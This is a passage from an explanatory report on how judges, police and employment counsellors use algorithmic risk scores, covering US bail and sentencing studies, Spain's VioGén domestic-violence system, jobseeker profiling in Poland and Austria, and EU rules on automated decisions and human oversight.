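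The judge may not have needed the printed assessment. Defendants with higher scores got stricter terms even when the judge did not see it, so the judge was already reaching similar conclusions from the police officer's sworn account and from what the lawyers said. The judge also saw the assessment in about half of the cases and may have applied its logic to the rest. It may not have been worth following the recommendations more closely either, since Imai and colleagues estimate that they were unnecessarily severe unless one counts a new crime as very harmful.

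The second trial took place in four Utah counties and produced a different result. Judges set bail from a file, without a hearing. The file held the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal records the judge looked up and, for a random half of defendants, the assessment. In the 9,855 first arrests that Imai and colleagues report on, judges released 24% of defendants on a promise to return when they had the assessment and 18% when they did not. With this many cases, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

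Utah's judges heard from no lawyers, so the assessment made up more of their information. They also had more room to become lenient, because without the assessment they imposed cash bail in about 82% of cases, compared with 25% in Dane County. Still, they mostly did not follow the advice. When the tool recommended release, judges who saw the recommendation released the defendant 28% of the time, compared with 20% for judges who did not.

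### What would happen under each decision

In Utah, among defendants whom the tool would have released and whose judges did not see its advice, 9.8% of those released on a promise were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who had to post cash bail. The judges may have been right to require cash bail because they spotted dangerous people whom the tool had missed. But the requirement may also have done harm, if time in jail cost some defendants a job or a home and made them more likely to offend.

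Imai and colleagues argue for a "triage score", which considers what a defendant would do under each possible decision. With two possible decisions and one yes-or-no outcome, there are four types of defendant.

| Type | If released | If the judge sets cash bail | What bail achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest | Nothing, at a cost to the defendant |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest | Prevents an arrest |
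| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest | Causes an arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest | Nothing |

An ordinary risk score lumps preventable defendants together with hopeless ones, and safe defendants with backlash ones.

Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released without bail. Bail would lower the first defendant's chance to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. If a new arrest counts as a loss of 1 and bail itself as a loss of 0.15, the first defendant's expected loss is 0.30 with release and 0.25 with bail, so bail is slightly better. The second's is 0.30 with release and 0.45 with bail, so release is better. A judge who sees only the two identical risk scores has no reason to treat the defendants differently. In the framework that Imai and colleagues use, relying on a risk score amounts to assuming that arrests after bail involve no loss. Both defendants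 would then appear to have an expected loss of 0.15 with bail and 0.30 without, and both would have to pay bail.

The framework can also include regret, which adds to the loss when a judge chooses a strict option and a lenient one would have turned out well. It can then treat bail for a safe defendant as worse than bail for a defendant whose rearrest it prevents, even though neither is arrested again.

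Nobody can observe the same defendant both jailed and released, so we cannot tell which type a given defendant is. The method instead estimates averages by comparing defendants with similar files whose judges decided differently. This works only if the researchers know everything that influenced the judge. Utah suits the method because judges there decided entirely from a file that the researchers could obtain. The researchers used a language model to turn the officers' written statements into data they could adjust for. The assumption would be much harder to defend in a court where the judge watches the defendant speak.

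Imai and colleagues then compared judges who had the assessment with judges who did not, under many weights for arrests, bail and regret. Judges with the assessment used cash bail less, so they did better as the weight on its harm increased. With other weights, judges did better without the assessment, or it was unclear from the data which group did better. The researchers also calculated the best simple rule for each set of weights. As the weights on bail and regret increased, the value of the judges' decisions, with or without the assessment, fell much faster than that of the simple rule. This suggests that both groups used cash bail too often, if its harm is taken seriously. The researchers have not built a triage score for courts, and a court that wanted one would first have to choose the weights.

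### Virginia: judges who spare the young

At sentencing, judges consider more than risk, including how much blame a person deserves. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. A low score for a nonviolent offender led to a recommendation to avoid jail or prison, while a high score for a sex offender allowed a longer sentence. Judges still made the final decision.

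Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores influenced judges. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of diversion from jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. Sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, and total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same.

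Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reshuffling reduced crime, as it should have if judges had been jailing the wrong people. They also found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time, much as in Kentucky.

Much of the explanation is how judges treated young defendants. Youth raises the score because it is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but judges have long considered it a reason for mercy. After the scores were introduced, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older ones, and their sentences grew by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 percentage points and 53%. Releasing people who were likely to offend again was an error if the only goal was to prevent reoffending, but the judges may have understood the risk and decided that a 19-year-old deserved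 a second chance. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again conclude in the published version of the study that judges departed from the advice in ways that suggest they had other objectives.

The researchers tested two other explanations. The first was that prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend later, which would cancel out the benefit of locking them up. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The second was that the score is a poor predictor. Even their improved version explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, although it sorted many defendants correctly into higher and lower risk.

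Black defendants had higher scores than others on average. Statewide, the researchers found no effect of the scores on racial gaps in sentencing, though they could not rule out a moderate one. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gaps widened, partly because judges there were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

Sentences for sex offenders fell overall, even though the new rule could only authorise longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover. Many judges told them in interviews that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have. This explanation is plausible and matches Albright's account of Kentucky, but the researchers could not test it directly in either case. The score ranked offenders but did not estimate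 how likely they were to reoffend, so it could hardly have persuaded judges that sex offenders as a group were safer than they had thought.

### Advice or presumption

According to *Judging Risk*, states have generally made risk scores advisory and have few rules on how to use them or review the results. The alternative is a presumption, which requires the judge to follow the recommendation unless there is a good reason not to, and lets another court examine that reason.

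The argument for a presumption starts with how judges perform on average. In the mid-Atlantic city, most overrides made decisions worse, and in Kentucky and Virginia the scores lost influence when judges could ignore them without consequence. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that scores are unlikely to be an effective means of reform unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from the recommended action. Slobogin (2023), a law professor at Vanderbilt University who calls the US pretrial system "a travesty", goes further, presenting evidence that giving risk instruments a larger role in pretrial decisions would significantly reduce detention without producing racially disparate results.

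Kentucky has also tried removing judges' discretion in minor cases, through a programme that automatically released people without bail if they were arrested for low-level offences. Albright (2025) found that the programme cut the total hours that arrestees spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 points, and new arrests rose by 0.7 points, though the rise in arrests could be due to chance. Across the group, there were 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed court date. Many people would accept that trade, but the programme covered only low-level arrests, so the results offer little evidence about defendants facing serious charges.

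The case for discretion is weaker if it rests on the 10% of judges who beat the tool. A court cannot easily give those judges more freedom than their colleagues, because estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably. It can try to learn from them by teaching other judges which facts deserve attention or by adding those facts to the formula.

A better argument for discretion is that a recommendation contains a policy choice as well as a forecast. Albright calculates that if Kentucky's legislature had wanted its recommendation to match what judges were already doing, it would have set the threshold at 4 points instead of 14. The forecasts would have been the same at either threshold. A binding score moves this choice from judges to whoever sets the threshold. Voters can hold legislators responsible for it, but a technical committee may be harder to hold responsible.

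Overriding a risk score is harder to defend in bail decisions than in sentencing. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may by law consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that makes misconduct more common is hard to justify, and a presumption in favor of following the score does little harm. At sentencing, the law allows judges to weigh blame, which a risk score ignores, and youth, which raises the score but can be a reason for leniency. In Virginia, a strict presumption at sentencing would have sent many more young people to prison.

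Even for bail, the presumption need not cover both lenient and strict recommendations. A judge who wrongly jails someone faces no visible consequences, so decisions harsher than the score recommends most need an outside check. Kentucky's law suited this purpose because it recommended leniency and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, but judges could get around it by citing "flight risk." A firmer version could require judges to explain why money is necessary for a particular defendant and whether that defendant can pay. The evidence about which reasons should count comes from a single city, though, and lacking a telephone might matter more where the court sends reminders by text.

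## VioGén in Spain: police scores for domestic violence

When the VioGén software rates the danger a woman faces from a violent partner, Spanish police may raise the rating but not lower it.

The VioGén software dates from July 2007, three years after Spain passed a law on violence against women by their current or former partners. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025, officers had used it in the cases of more than 831,500 women, according to the interior ministry protocol that now governs the system, *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025). The software uses fixed weights and thresholds and does not learn from new cases.

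### From the interview to a risk level

When a woman reports her partner, an officer interviews her and fills in a risk form. The form introduced in 2019 has 35 indicators, such as whether the man's threats have become worse in the past six months, whether he abuses drugs or alcohol, and whether she has told him she wants to leave. The officer marks each one yes, no or not known.

Under the protocol, officers should check the woman's account against other sources, including witnesses, relatives, the accused man and any documents. They must produce a first rating before she leaves the station. They can then correct the form for up to 72 hours, until they send the file to the court.

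Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how the previous form was scored. Each indicator that the officer marked as present added a fixed number of points. The developers based these weights on the cases of 3,907 women who went to the police in autumn 2015, and followed most of the cases for five to seven months. They doubled the weights of most of the 13 indicators that they linked to homicide, such as death threats and the use of weapons. A total of up to 9.4 points meant negligible risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium, up to 45.3 high, and anything above that extreme.

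Suppose a woman's answers add up to 19 points, which is low risk. A neighbour then tells the officer about death threats that the woman was too frightened to mention. If that indicator is worth 4 points, the total rises to 23, which is medium risk. An indicator that the officer marks as unknown adds nothing, so the rating tends to be lower when the interview is rushed or the woman is frightened.

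The developers chose the thresholds so that few women in danger would fall into the bottom level, most of the serious cases would reach at least medium, and the size of each group would suit the resources police had for protection.

In 2019 the ministry added a second calculation, which estimates the risk of homicide. It can raise the level automatically and mark the case as one of "special relevance" for judges and prosecutors.

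### What each level brings

The measures in the table are compulsory under the 2025 protocol, and each level also includes those of the levels below it.

| Level | For the woman | For the man | Next assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, contact by phone or in person | Police ask him to hand over any licensed weapons | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise within 90 |
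| Medium | An interview in person, occasional patrols near her home, work and children's schools | Police check that he is obeying court orders | Within 30 days |
| High | Help to consider moving elsewhere if police have not found him | Frequent random checks on his movements; police ask prosecutors to seek an electronic tag | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection by officers in person | Intensive monitoring of his movements | Within 72 hours |

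Patrols begin at medium risk, so the step from low to medium matters to the largest number of women. At the end of 2021, 87% of the 69,469 active cases were below medium, according to figures in Eticas's audit. Only 0.02%, or about 14 cases, were extreme.

An officer can raise the level after completing the form if there are signs of danger that the form's indicators do not capture. The rule does not mention a supervisor's approval. Raising the level commits the police to more work, and an officer who lacks the staff for the required measures must refer the problem to superiors.

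### Where the 95% figure comes from

In about 95% of cases, officers keep the risk level VioGén assigns. Eticas traces this figure to Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis at the Autonomous University of Madrid. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also attributes it to a 2014 study. A 2024 New York Times investigation, republished by The Star, attributes it to Spanish officials. A later Times article, published in The Star as *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), presents it as the Times's own finding.

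All of these reports may rest on one measurement. The officials may have had newer data, but it would be a coincidence if the rate had stayed the same through the ministry's protocol revisions in 2016 and 2019. Eticas also writes in one place that 95% of officers left the level unchanged. That is a different claim, because if officers raise 5% of levels, every one of them may do so occasionally.

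### What such high adherence could mean

The ban on lowering a level inflates the adherence rate, because an officer who thinks a rating is too high has to leave it, and the case counts as agreement. If an officer ignored the software and drew levels at random, in the proportions of the active cases in 2021, the officer's level would match the software's about 39% of the time, be higher about 30% of the time and be lower about 30% of the time. Only the higher ones could become overrides, so the recorded adherence rate would be about 70%. The actual recorded rate of 95% is well above that, but it is less impressive than it would be if officers could also lower levels.

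Officers can also disagree with a score without overriding it. They may revise the form before the file goes to court, so an officer who disagrees with the result could change a doubtful answer. The records would then show a new score that the officer accepted.

There are at least four possible reasons why officers so rarely raise a level, and each would leave different traces in the data.

| Explanation | Why it is plausible | Data that would support it |
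|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The officer and the software rely on the same interview | Officers who rate a case before seeing the software's level usually choose the same one |
| Automation bias | Only about 2,000 of the 27,000 officers involved specialise in gender violence | Officers choose a higher level at first, then abandon it when they see the software's |
| Lack of time | In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women | Officers raise fewer levels on busy shifts than on quiet ones, in similar cases |
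| Fear of blame | An officer who keeps the level can say that he followed the procedure | Officers choose higher levels in anonymous tests than in cases that carry their names |

Fear of blame could also lead officers to raise the risk level, because if a man attacks again, an officer who raised it is less open to blame than one who left it low. Blame would explain the 95% only if officers worried more about misusing scarce patrols, or about departing from the procedure, than about missing a woman in danger.

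Limited evidence suggests that officers rely on the software more when they lack time. Eticas cites research from 2020 that found this happened as the pandemic increased their workload, but it gives no figures. A police union told the Times that officers in many provinces were overwhelmed.

The ministry could learn much more by asking officers, in a random sample of cases, to record their own risk level before seeing the software's. Suppose they then raised the software's level in 5 of 100 cases. If their own first rating had been higher than the software's in 6 cases, they mostly agreed with it. If it had been higher in 20, they gave up a more cautious view 15 times. Comparing busy and quiet shifts would help to show why they did so. Following those 15 women would show whether the officers had been right to worry, although any protection the women received would make the results harder to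 interpret. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, told the Times that people should state their decision before they see the machine's.

### Further harm after a low rating

About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported being harmed again, according to interior ministry figures in the Times investigation. The ratings put the two groups in the right order, but 14% is a lot for a level called "low".

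These percentages leave out harm that women did not report. A woman whose first report brought her little protection may see no point in making another. The article also gives no follow-up period and no matching figures for the higher risk levels, so it doesn't show how well the software separates women in great danger from the rest. A 2017 study by VioGén's developers, which AlgorithmWatch describes, put the software's accuracy at ranking cases between 0.66 and 0.80, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

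The government also reports that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. VioGén may have contributed, but the figures include no comparison group, and they depend on how many women go back to the police.

### Killings among women with low ratings

The Times examined reports that a Spanish judicial agency published between 2010 and 2022. The reports included the ratings of 98 women who were later killed by partners or former partners, and 55 of these women had been rated negligible or low risk. The ministry replied that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. It declined to release the ratings of all 247 women killed by men after a VioGén assessment since 2007.

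The 55 deaths are serious, and the system gave those women little protection. But the deaths alone do not measure the software's accuracy, because most women have low ratings. In 2024, 83% of active cases were in the bottom two levels. If the ratings were unrelated to danger, about 81 of the 98 women killed would have come from those levels. Only 55 did, which implies that men killed women with higher ratings at roughly four times the rate of women with lower ratings. This estimate is rough because the share of low ratings has changed over the years and active cases do not include all the women police have assessed.

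Protection also distorts the count. Imagine 100 women whose partners would kill them if the police did nothing. The software gives 90 of them a high rating, and protection saves 85 of those. The 10 with low ratings get no patrols and die. Ten of the 15 women killed, or two-thirds, had low ratings, although the software had identified 90% of the women in mortal danger. More effective protection would increase the share of deaths among women with low ratings.

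Killings are also far rarer than sepsis, so false alarms are an even bigger problem than on hospital wards. In the developers' own study, which Eticas cites, the homicide calculation flagged 84% of the cases that ended in a killing and 40% of those that did not. The ministry says that about 0.03% of the women in VioGén have been killed. Among 100,000 women, the calculation would therefore flag about 25 of the 30 who were later killed, along with nearly 40,000 others, which is more women than police can guard around the clock.

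A proper test of accuracy would report the rate of further violence at every risk level over the same period, along with the protection each woman received. Better ranking would not show whether women with low ratings get enough help.

### The score goes to court

VioGén generates a report that the police include in the file for the judge and the prosecutor. It lists every indicator with its answer and gives the final risk level. Some reports carry an extra notice, for example that the case could become lethal or that children may be in danger. Police send the results of later assessments only if the level has risen or the court asked for a new assessment.

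The *Guía de Procedimiento de la Valoración Policial del Riesgo 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), an official guide for police, describes the VioGén result as a probabilistic aid to decisions that does not prove the reported facts. A low risk level does not disprove them either, but a judge may read it that way. As with bail, a judge who refuses protection can cite the official score.

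In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman, who was 26 and lived near Seville, went to the police after her husband punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours, and VioGén rated the risk of further abuse as negligible. The next day she asked a court for a restraining order. The judge refused, citing the VioGén rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he killed her. In 2020, her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately and to protect her.

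Nobody can know whether the judge would have granted the order without the rating, but the case shows how one assessment can reduce protection first from the police and then from the court. The judge may also have counted the husband's clean record twice, since it had probably already lowered the rating.

A judge who refuses an order partly because of a low police rating in turn makes it easier for the police to close the case. Under the 2025 protocol, officers may stop following a low-risk case if no court measures are in force, provided that they have contacted the woman, reassessed the risk and seen no sign that the man will attack again. The protocol has some safeguards against closing cases too easily, including a period of supervision for women whose level was recently medium or higher.

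### The Eticas audit

Eticas, a Barcelona group that audits algorithms, offered to examine VioGén confidentially and for free. The ministry did not accept the offer or give Eticas the original data, so the group worked from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors of domestic violence. Eticas interviewed 31 women who had gone through the system, surveyed seven lawyers and analysed public records of killings.

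More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in a state of shock, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. About 35% had never learned their risk level. Eticas acknowledges that the women came from a survivors' network and may not be typical. Still, their accounts suggest a weakness that a better formula would not fix, because officers can enter only what a woman is able to tell them or what they have time to find out elsewhere.

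The statistical findings are weaker. Eticas looked at 126 women who had reported abuse before a partner killed them between 2009 and 2019. It counted the 71 without a protection order as cases that VioGén had missed. But judges grant protection orders, and the records did not include the women's VioGén ratings. Eticas acknowledges that its data also reflect judges' decisions, yet it concludes that VioGén gave lower ratings to women without children. In its data, 48 of 100 mothers had protection orders, compared with 6 of 21 women without children. With so few women, the difference could easily be due to chance, and even a real difference could have come from the courts.

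Eticas also argues that VioGén gives only as many extreme ratings as the police have the resources to handle. Resources did influence where the developers set the thresholds, but the software has no daily quota, and according to the protocol the thresholds do not change as the system runs. The share of active cases rated medium or above rose from 6% in 2015 to 13% in 2021. A busy local station does not lower a woman's rating, although the officer may have less time to complete the form well.

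The audit's most important complaint is that outside researchers cannot check the results of VioGén studies, most of which come from people who work for the ministry or the police or have ties to them. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create the system, told AlgorithmWatch in writing that it was a "simple algorithm" but declined to disclose the exact formula. Answering similar criticism from the Times, the ministry called it an "incontestable fact" that VioGén had helped to reduce violence against women, and said homicides are too rare to predict accurately. Neither reply explains why independent researchers could not examine the data under confidentiality rules.

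### The 2025 overhaul

In January 2025, the government announced VioGén 2, which officials described as a long-planned update. The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025.

The most visible change is that the "negligible" level no longer exists. Ministerio de Igualdad lists this level as "no apreciado", or "not detected", in its account of the old system. The interior ministry explained that the name was misleading because some women with that rating had later suffered serious attacks. Women who would have received that rating are now rated "low". Officers must also enter more information and tell each woman her level, the main reasons for it and the dangers she faces. They draw up a personal safety plan with her.

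Some changes guard against lowering protection too soon. In cases of special relevance rated medium or high, officers must wait at least seven days before the first follow-up assessment, so that the rating does not drop sharply just after an attack. If a case has recently been serious, police must keep the woman under supervision for at least three months before closing it. Officers still cannot lower a level by hand.

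The new platform is also meant to help agencies share information. Ministerio del Interior's *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2025) publishes an agreement that brings Andalusia's regional units into the platform. The official statistics for 31 October 2025 already use the four new levels (Ministerio del Interior, 2025).

There appears to be no published evaluation of whether women have suffered less violence since the change. Producing one will be hard because the protocol has a single start date. A staggered introduction, like that of the sepsis alert on Saudi hospital wards, would have made it easier.

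The new labels will also make the system look better even if nothing else changes. With the 2021 mix of cases, merging the old "negligible" and "low" groups would lower the rate of further harm in the "low" level from 14% to about 11%, because that level would include the women previously rated "negligible". Adherence would also rise, since officers can no longer raise a case from negligible to low. The officer who drew levels at random would record an adherence rate of about 89%, up from 70%. If the ministry kept the total points behind each rating, researchers could still divide the low group at the old threshold and compare results from before and after the change.

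## Employment offices: scores that sort jobseekers

A higher VioGén rating brings a woman more police protection, whereas an employment office's score determines which group a jobseeker joins, and so which services a counsellor may offer. A patient whom a triage nurse rates too low usually still sees a doctor, only later, but a jobseeker in the wrong group may never be offered the course that would have helped.

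The people with the worst prospects don't necessarily get the most help. Suppose three jobseekers have an 80%, a 45% and a 10% chance of finding work within six months, and a training course would raise these chances to 85%, 60% and 14%. The course helps the second person most, so an office with few places might reserve them for people with similar chances. But the score estimates only each person's chance without the course, and the office assumes the same gain for everyone in a group.

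That assumption can be badly wrong for an individual. The jobseeker with a 10% chance might be a welder whose certificate has lapsed, and a short course might raise his chance to 60%. If the only thing the model's data include about his training is that he once finished an apprenticeship, the model cannot distinguish him from others at 10%. And if nobody in the lowest group gets the course, the office cannot learn from its records that the course would have worked for him.

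### Poland: profiles that closed doors

Poland's labour ministry introduced its scoring system in May 2014, according to Privacy International's *Poland profiles unemployed to determine access to job search assistance*. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the software, describes how staff had to profile every unemployed person in the country.

The questionnaire had 24 questions. They measured a person's "distance from the labour market" and readiness to enter or return to it, according to the Eticas Foundation, the group that later audited VioGén. A counsellor asked the questions and entered the replies in the computer. Each reply scored between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined which of three profiles the person was assigned, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and human rights.

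The questions sounded open, but the counsellor had to fit each reply to a fixed list. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the answers from jobseekers to prevent abuse. Jobseekers therefore couldn't notice when a counsellor had picked the wrong answer.

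Profile I, for people closest to work, held 2% of the unemployed. Profile II held 65% and gave access to the widest range of programmes. Profile III, for people furthest from work, held 33%. In many cases the profile blocked a person from particular kinds of help, and HIIG reports that the rules made a profile hard to change.

Counsellors could change a profile but seldom did, and the share usually reported is fewer than one in 100. The usual explanations are lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the software was objective. Counsellors also had to justify a change but not a decision to accept the profile, which gave them another reason to leave it as it was. *Between the Algorithm’s Recommendation and the Individual’s Will* argues more generally that duties to give reasons can make it burdensome for staff to depart from a machine's recommendation.

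*How Context Matters*, a study of how Polish counsellors oversaw the software, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to over-rely on machines. It also considers the influence of policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. Warning staff about automation bias will achieve little if they have so many jobseekers to see that they lack the time to question the scores.

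The adherence rate, above 99%, is far higher than the 53% or so expected if counsellors ignored the software and drew profiles at random in the national proportions. But it probably understates how much influence counsellors had, because they filled in the answers, as the Spanish officers did. A counsellor who thought a client belonged in profile II could choose answers that led there.

The tool's quality does not explain why counsellors accepted so many profiles. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that the tool used unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model. Its designers also misconceived the main variable and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than the results of their analysis.

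The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, collected statistics from 100 job centres and interviewed officials and unemployed people. It called for legislation to replace internal rules and for a right to appeal against a profile. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, had to set out which data the offices could use for profiling. The ruling was based on where the rules were set out, so it did not settle whether counsellors, who could change a profile but almost never did, were really making the decisions. The government abandoned the scheme in 2019.

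### Portugal and Flanders: scores that inform

A score can also leave the choice of service to the counsellor. In Portugal, counsellors use a system's estimate of each person's risk of long-term unemployment when they assign services (Nova SBE, *Algorithmic long-term unemployment risk assessment in use*, 2024). *Algorithmic Long-Term Unemployment Risk Assessment in Use* (Zejnilović, Lavado and colleagues, 2020) examines both what the counsellors thought of this score and how they used it. Studying both is useful because opinions are a poor guide to behaviour, as the small experiment with nurses described earlier suggests.

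Counsellors in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, appear to have valuable private information that a risk score lacks. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared assignment to counselling by algorithm, by the jobseekers themselves and by counsellors. The algorithm assigned only a small fraction of the people in the sample. The counsellors' information is a reason to leave them some discretion, but the study does not show that they would combine it well with a score. Most of the bail judges who saw a score failed to do this.

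### Austria: ten facts and a forecast

Austria's employment service, the AMS, began work in 2016 on a system called AMAS. The most reliable description of it is in a 2023 judgment of the country's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), *Ro 2021/04/0010-11*.

AMAS estimated how likely a jobseeker was to be in work for a set number of days within a set future period. It used ten facts: age group, gender, country group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, earlier career, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered with the AMS. It did not use motivation, addiction, debt, housing or how well people could help themselves. Education had only three levels, according to PPC Land's trade press report *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*.

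| Forecast chances | What the AMS planned to offer |
|---|---|
| High | Quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to every service |
| Low | 90% to 95% of the support measures, but no expensive specialist training |

Counsellors had the final say. They were meant to use the forecast as a starting point in an interview, discuss the jobseeker's strengths and obstacles, and agree on a strategy with the jobseeker. If the two disagreed about the jobseeker's chances, the counsellor had to record this.

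The choice between medium and low mattered most because a low score could rule out the expensive courses. A jobseeker with care duties might be put in the low group because people with care duties had found less work in the past. If her counsellor learned that her mother now looked after the children, that would be a good reason to move her up. If the counsellor never asked, she would be denied the training partly because of other people's past results.

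The AMS tested the system from the end of 2018 and planned to make it compulsory from 1 January 2021, but the Austrian data protection authority stopped it before then.

### When the law treats a decision as human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with safeguards permits them, or the person explicitly consents. An employment office without such a law therefore has to show that a person makes the decision.

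EU guidelines require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so a person who merely clicks "accept" is not enough. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which quotes the guidelines, adds that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

The EU Court of Justice tightened the rule on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, which datenrecht.ch's *ECJ C‑634/21* calls the most important credit agency in Germany. SCHUFA scored how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks then decided whether to lend. The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the organisation that receives it draws strongly on it. A narrower reading would have treated the score as only preparation for the bank's decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse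 a loan in almost every case.

The judges wanted to close a gap in people's rights. Under the narrow reading, a rejected applicant could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because the bank had made the decision. But the bank generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, points out that the ruling leaves open when a score stops being decisive and how an organisation could prove that a score is not decisive. The Austrian dispute centred on the same uncertainty.

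| Date | Decision on AMAS | View of the counsellor's final say |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2020 | The data protection authority bans it from 2021 unless the AMS has a proper legal basis | Only internal rules protect it, and some counsellors might rely on the forecast alone |
| 18 December 2020 | The Federal Administrative Court lifts the ban | Counsellors decide, so Article 22 does not apply |
| 21 December 2023 | The Supreme Administrative Court overturns that ruling | The final say is not enough if the forecast largely determines the group |
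| 1 September 2025 | The Federal Administrative Court lifts the ban again | Counsellors play a substantive part |

The authority had argued in the first round that counsellors with little time for each interview would routinely adopt the forecast. The Federal Administrative Court treated this as a separate question of whether the AMS followed its own rules. After the SCHUFA judgment, that answer was no longer sufficient. The Supreme Administrative Court accepted that training and instructions might show that counsellors did not rely solely on AMAS, but wrote that the forecast could still be decisive. The lower court had to reexamine the case because it had not established which other facts counsellors considered or how much weight they gave them.

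In the closing paragraphs of its 2023 judgment, the court explained that it could not yet settle whether the forecast was an automated decision, because the facts were missing. Some readers have nevertheless taken the judgment to classify the forecast as one, including Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*.

The Federal Administrative Court established those facts in 2025. According to PPC Land, it found that counsellors always interviewed jobseekers before assessing their chances. Counsellors could see an explanation of the forecast and ask a specialist in the office to check it. They could correct it, and sometimes had to, and the software could not overwrite their corrections. The AMS also monitored corrections so that it could step in if counsellors routinely accepted the forecast. The authority cited expert reports that people tend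 to adopt such recommendations, but the court saw no sign that AMS counsellors would do so.

These are sensible safeguards, and Polish counsellors had few of them. But they mostly show what the AMS told its staff to do. PPC Land's account of the ruling does not include how often counsellors departed from the forecast during the pilot, and that figure may be impossible to recover. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 and lost about €2.5 million of work.

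The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The result makes no difference to jobseekers, because the AMS does not plan to revive AMAS. Its head, Johannes Kopf, told reporters that too much time had passed and that the service would probably use AI today instead of the older regression method.

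A later Austrian ruling affects how people could challenge a successor to the employment office's tool. In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) overturned a judgment about a man who wanted an explanation of his credit score. The lower court had assumed it was enough that a company might have used the score. The higher court required evidence of a specific decision about him that relied heavily on it. By the same logic, a jobseeker would probably need to show how the forecast affected his own case, and the employment office holds most of the evidence.

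### Measuring how strongly staff draw on a score

High adherence alone, like the 95% rate among Spanish police, is not enough to tell whether staff rely heavily on a score. An office could find out by hiding the forecast from counsellors in a random sample of cases and comparing the groups they choose with those the forecast would have proposed.

Take two invented offices where counsellors who see the forecast depart from it in 4 of every 100 cases.

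| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement when counsellors see the forecast | 4 in 100 | 4 in 100 |
| Disagreement when they do not see it | 30 in 100 | 6 in 100 |
| Decisions the forecast changed, at least | 26 in 100 | 2 in 100 |

Both offices have an adherence rate of 96%. In Office A, the forecast changed the group of at least a quarter of jobseekers, which looks like a strong influence. In Office B, counsellors would have chosen nearly the same groups without it. A judge would have to decide where between 2 and 26 the influence becomes strong, but the argument would be about evidence rather than training manuals. The test measures only influence. If the forecast is better than the counsellors in Office A, following it may be good for jobseekers even though it legally counts as an automated decision.

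### The oversight rule in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and ignore, override or stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

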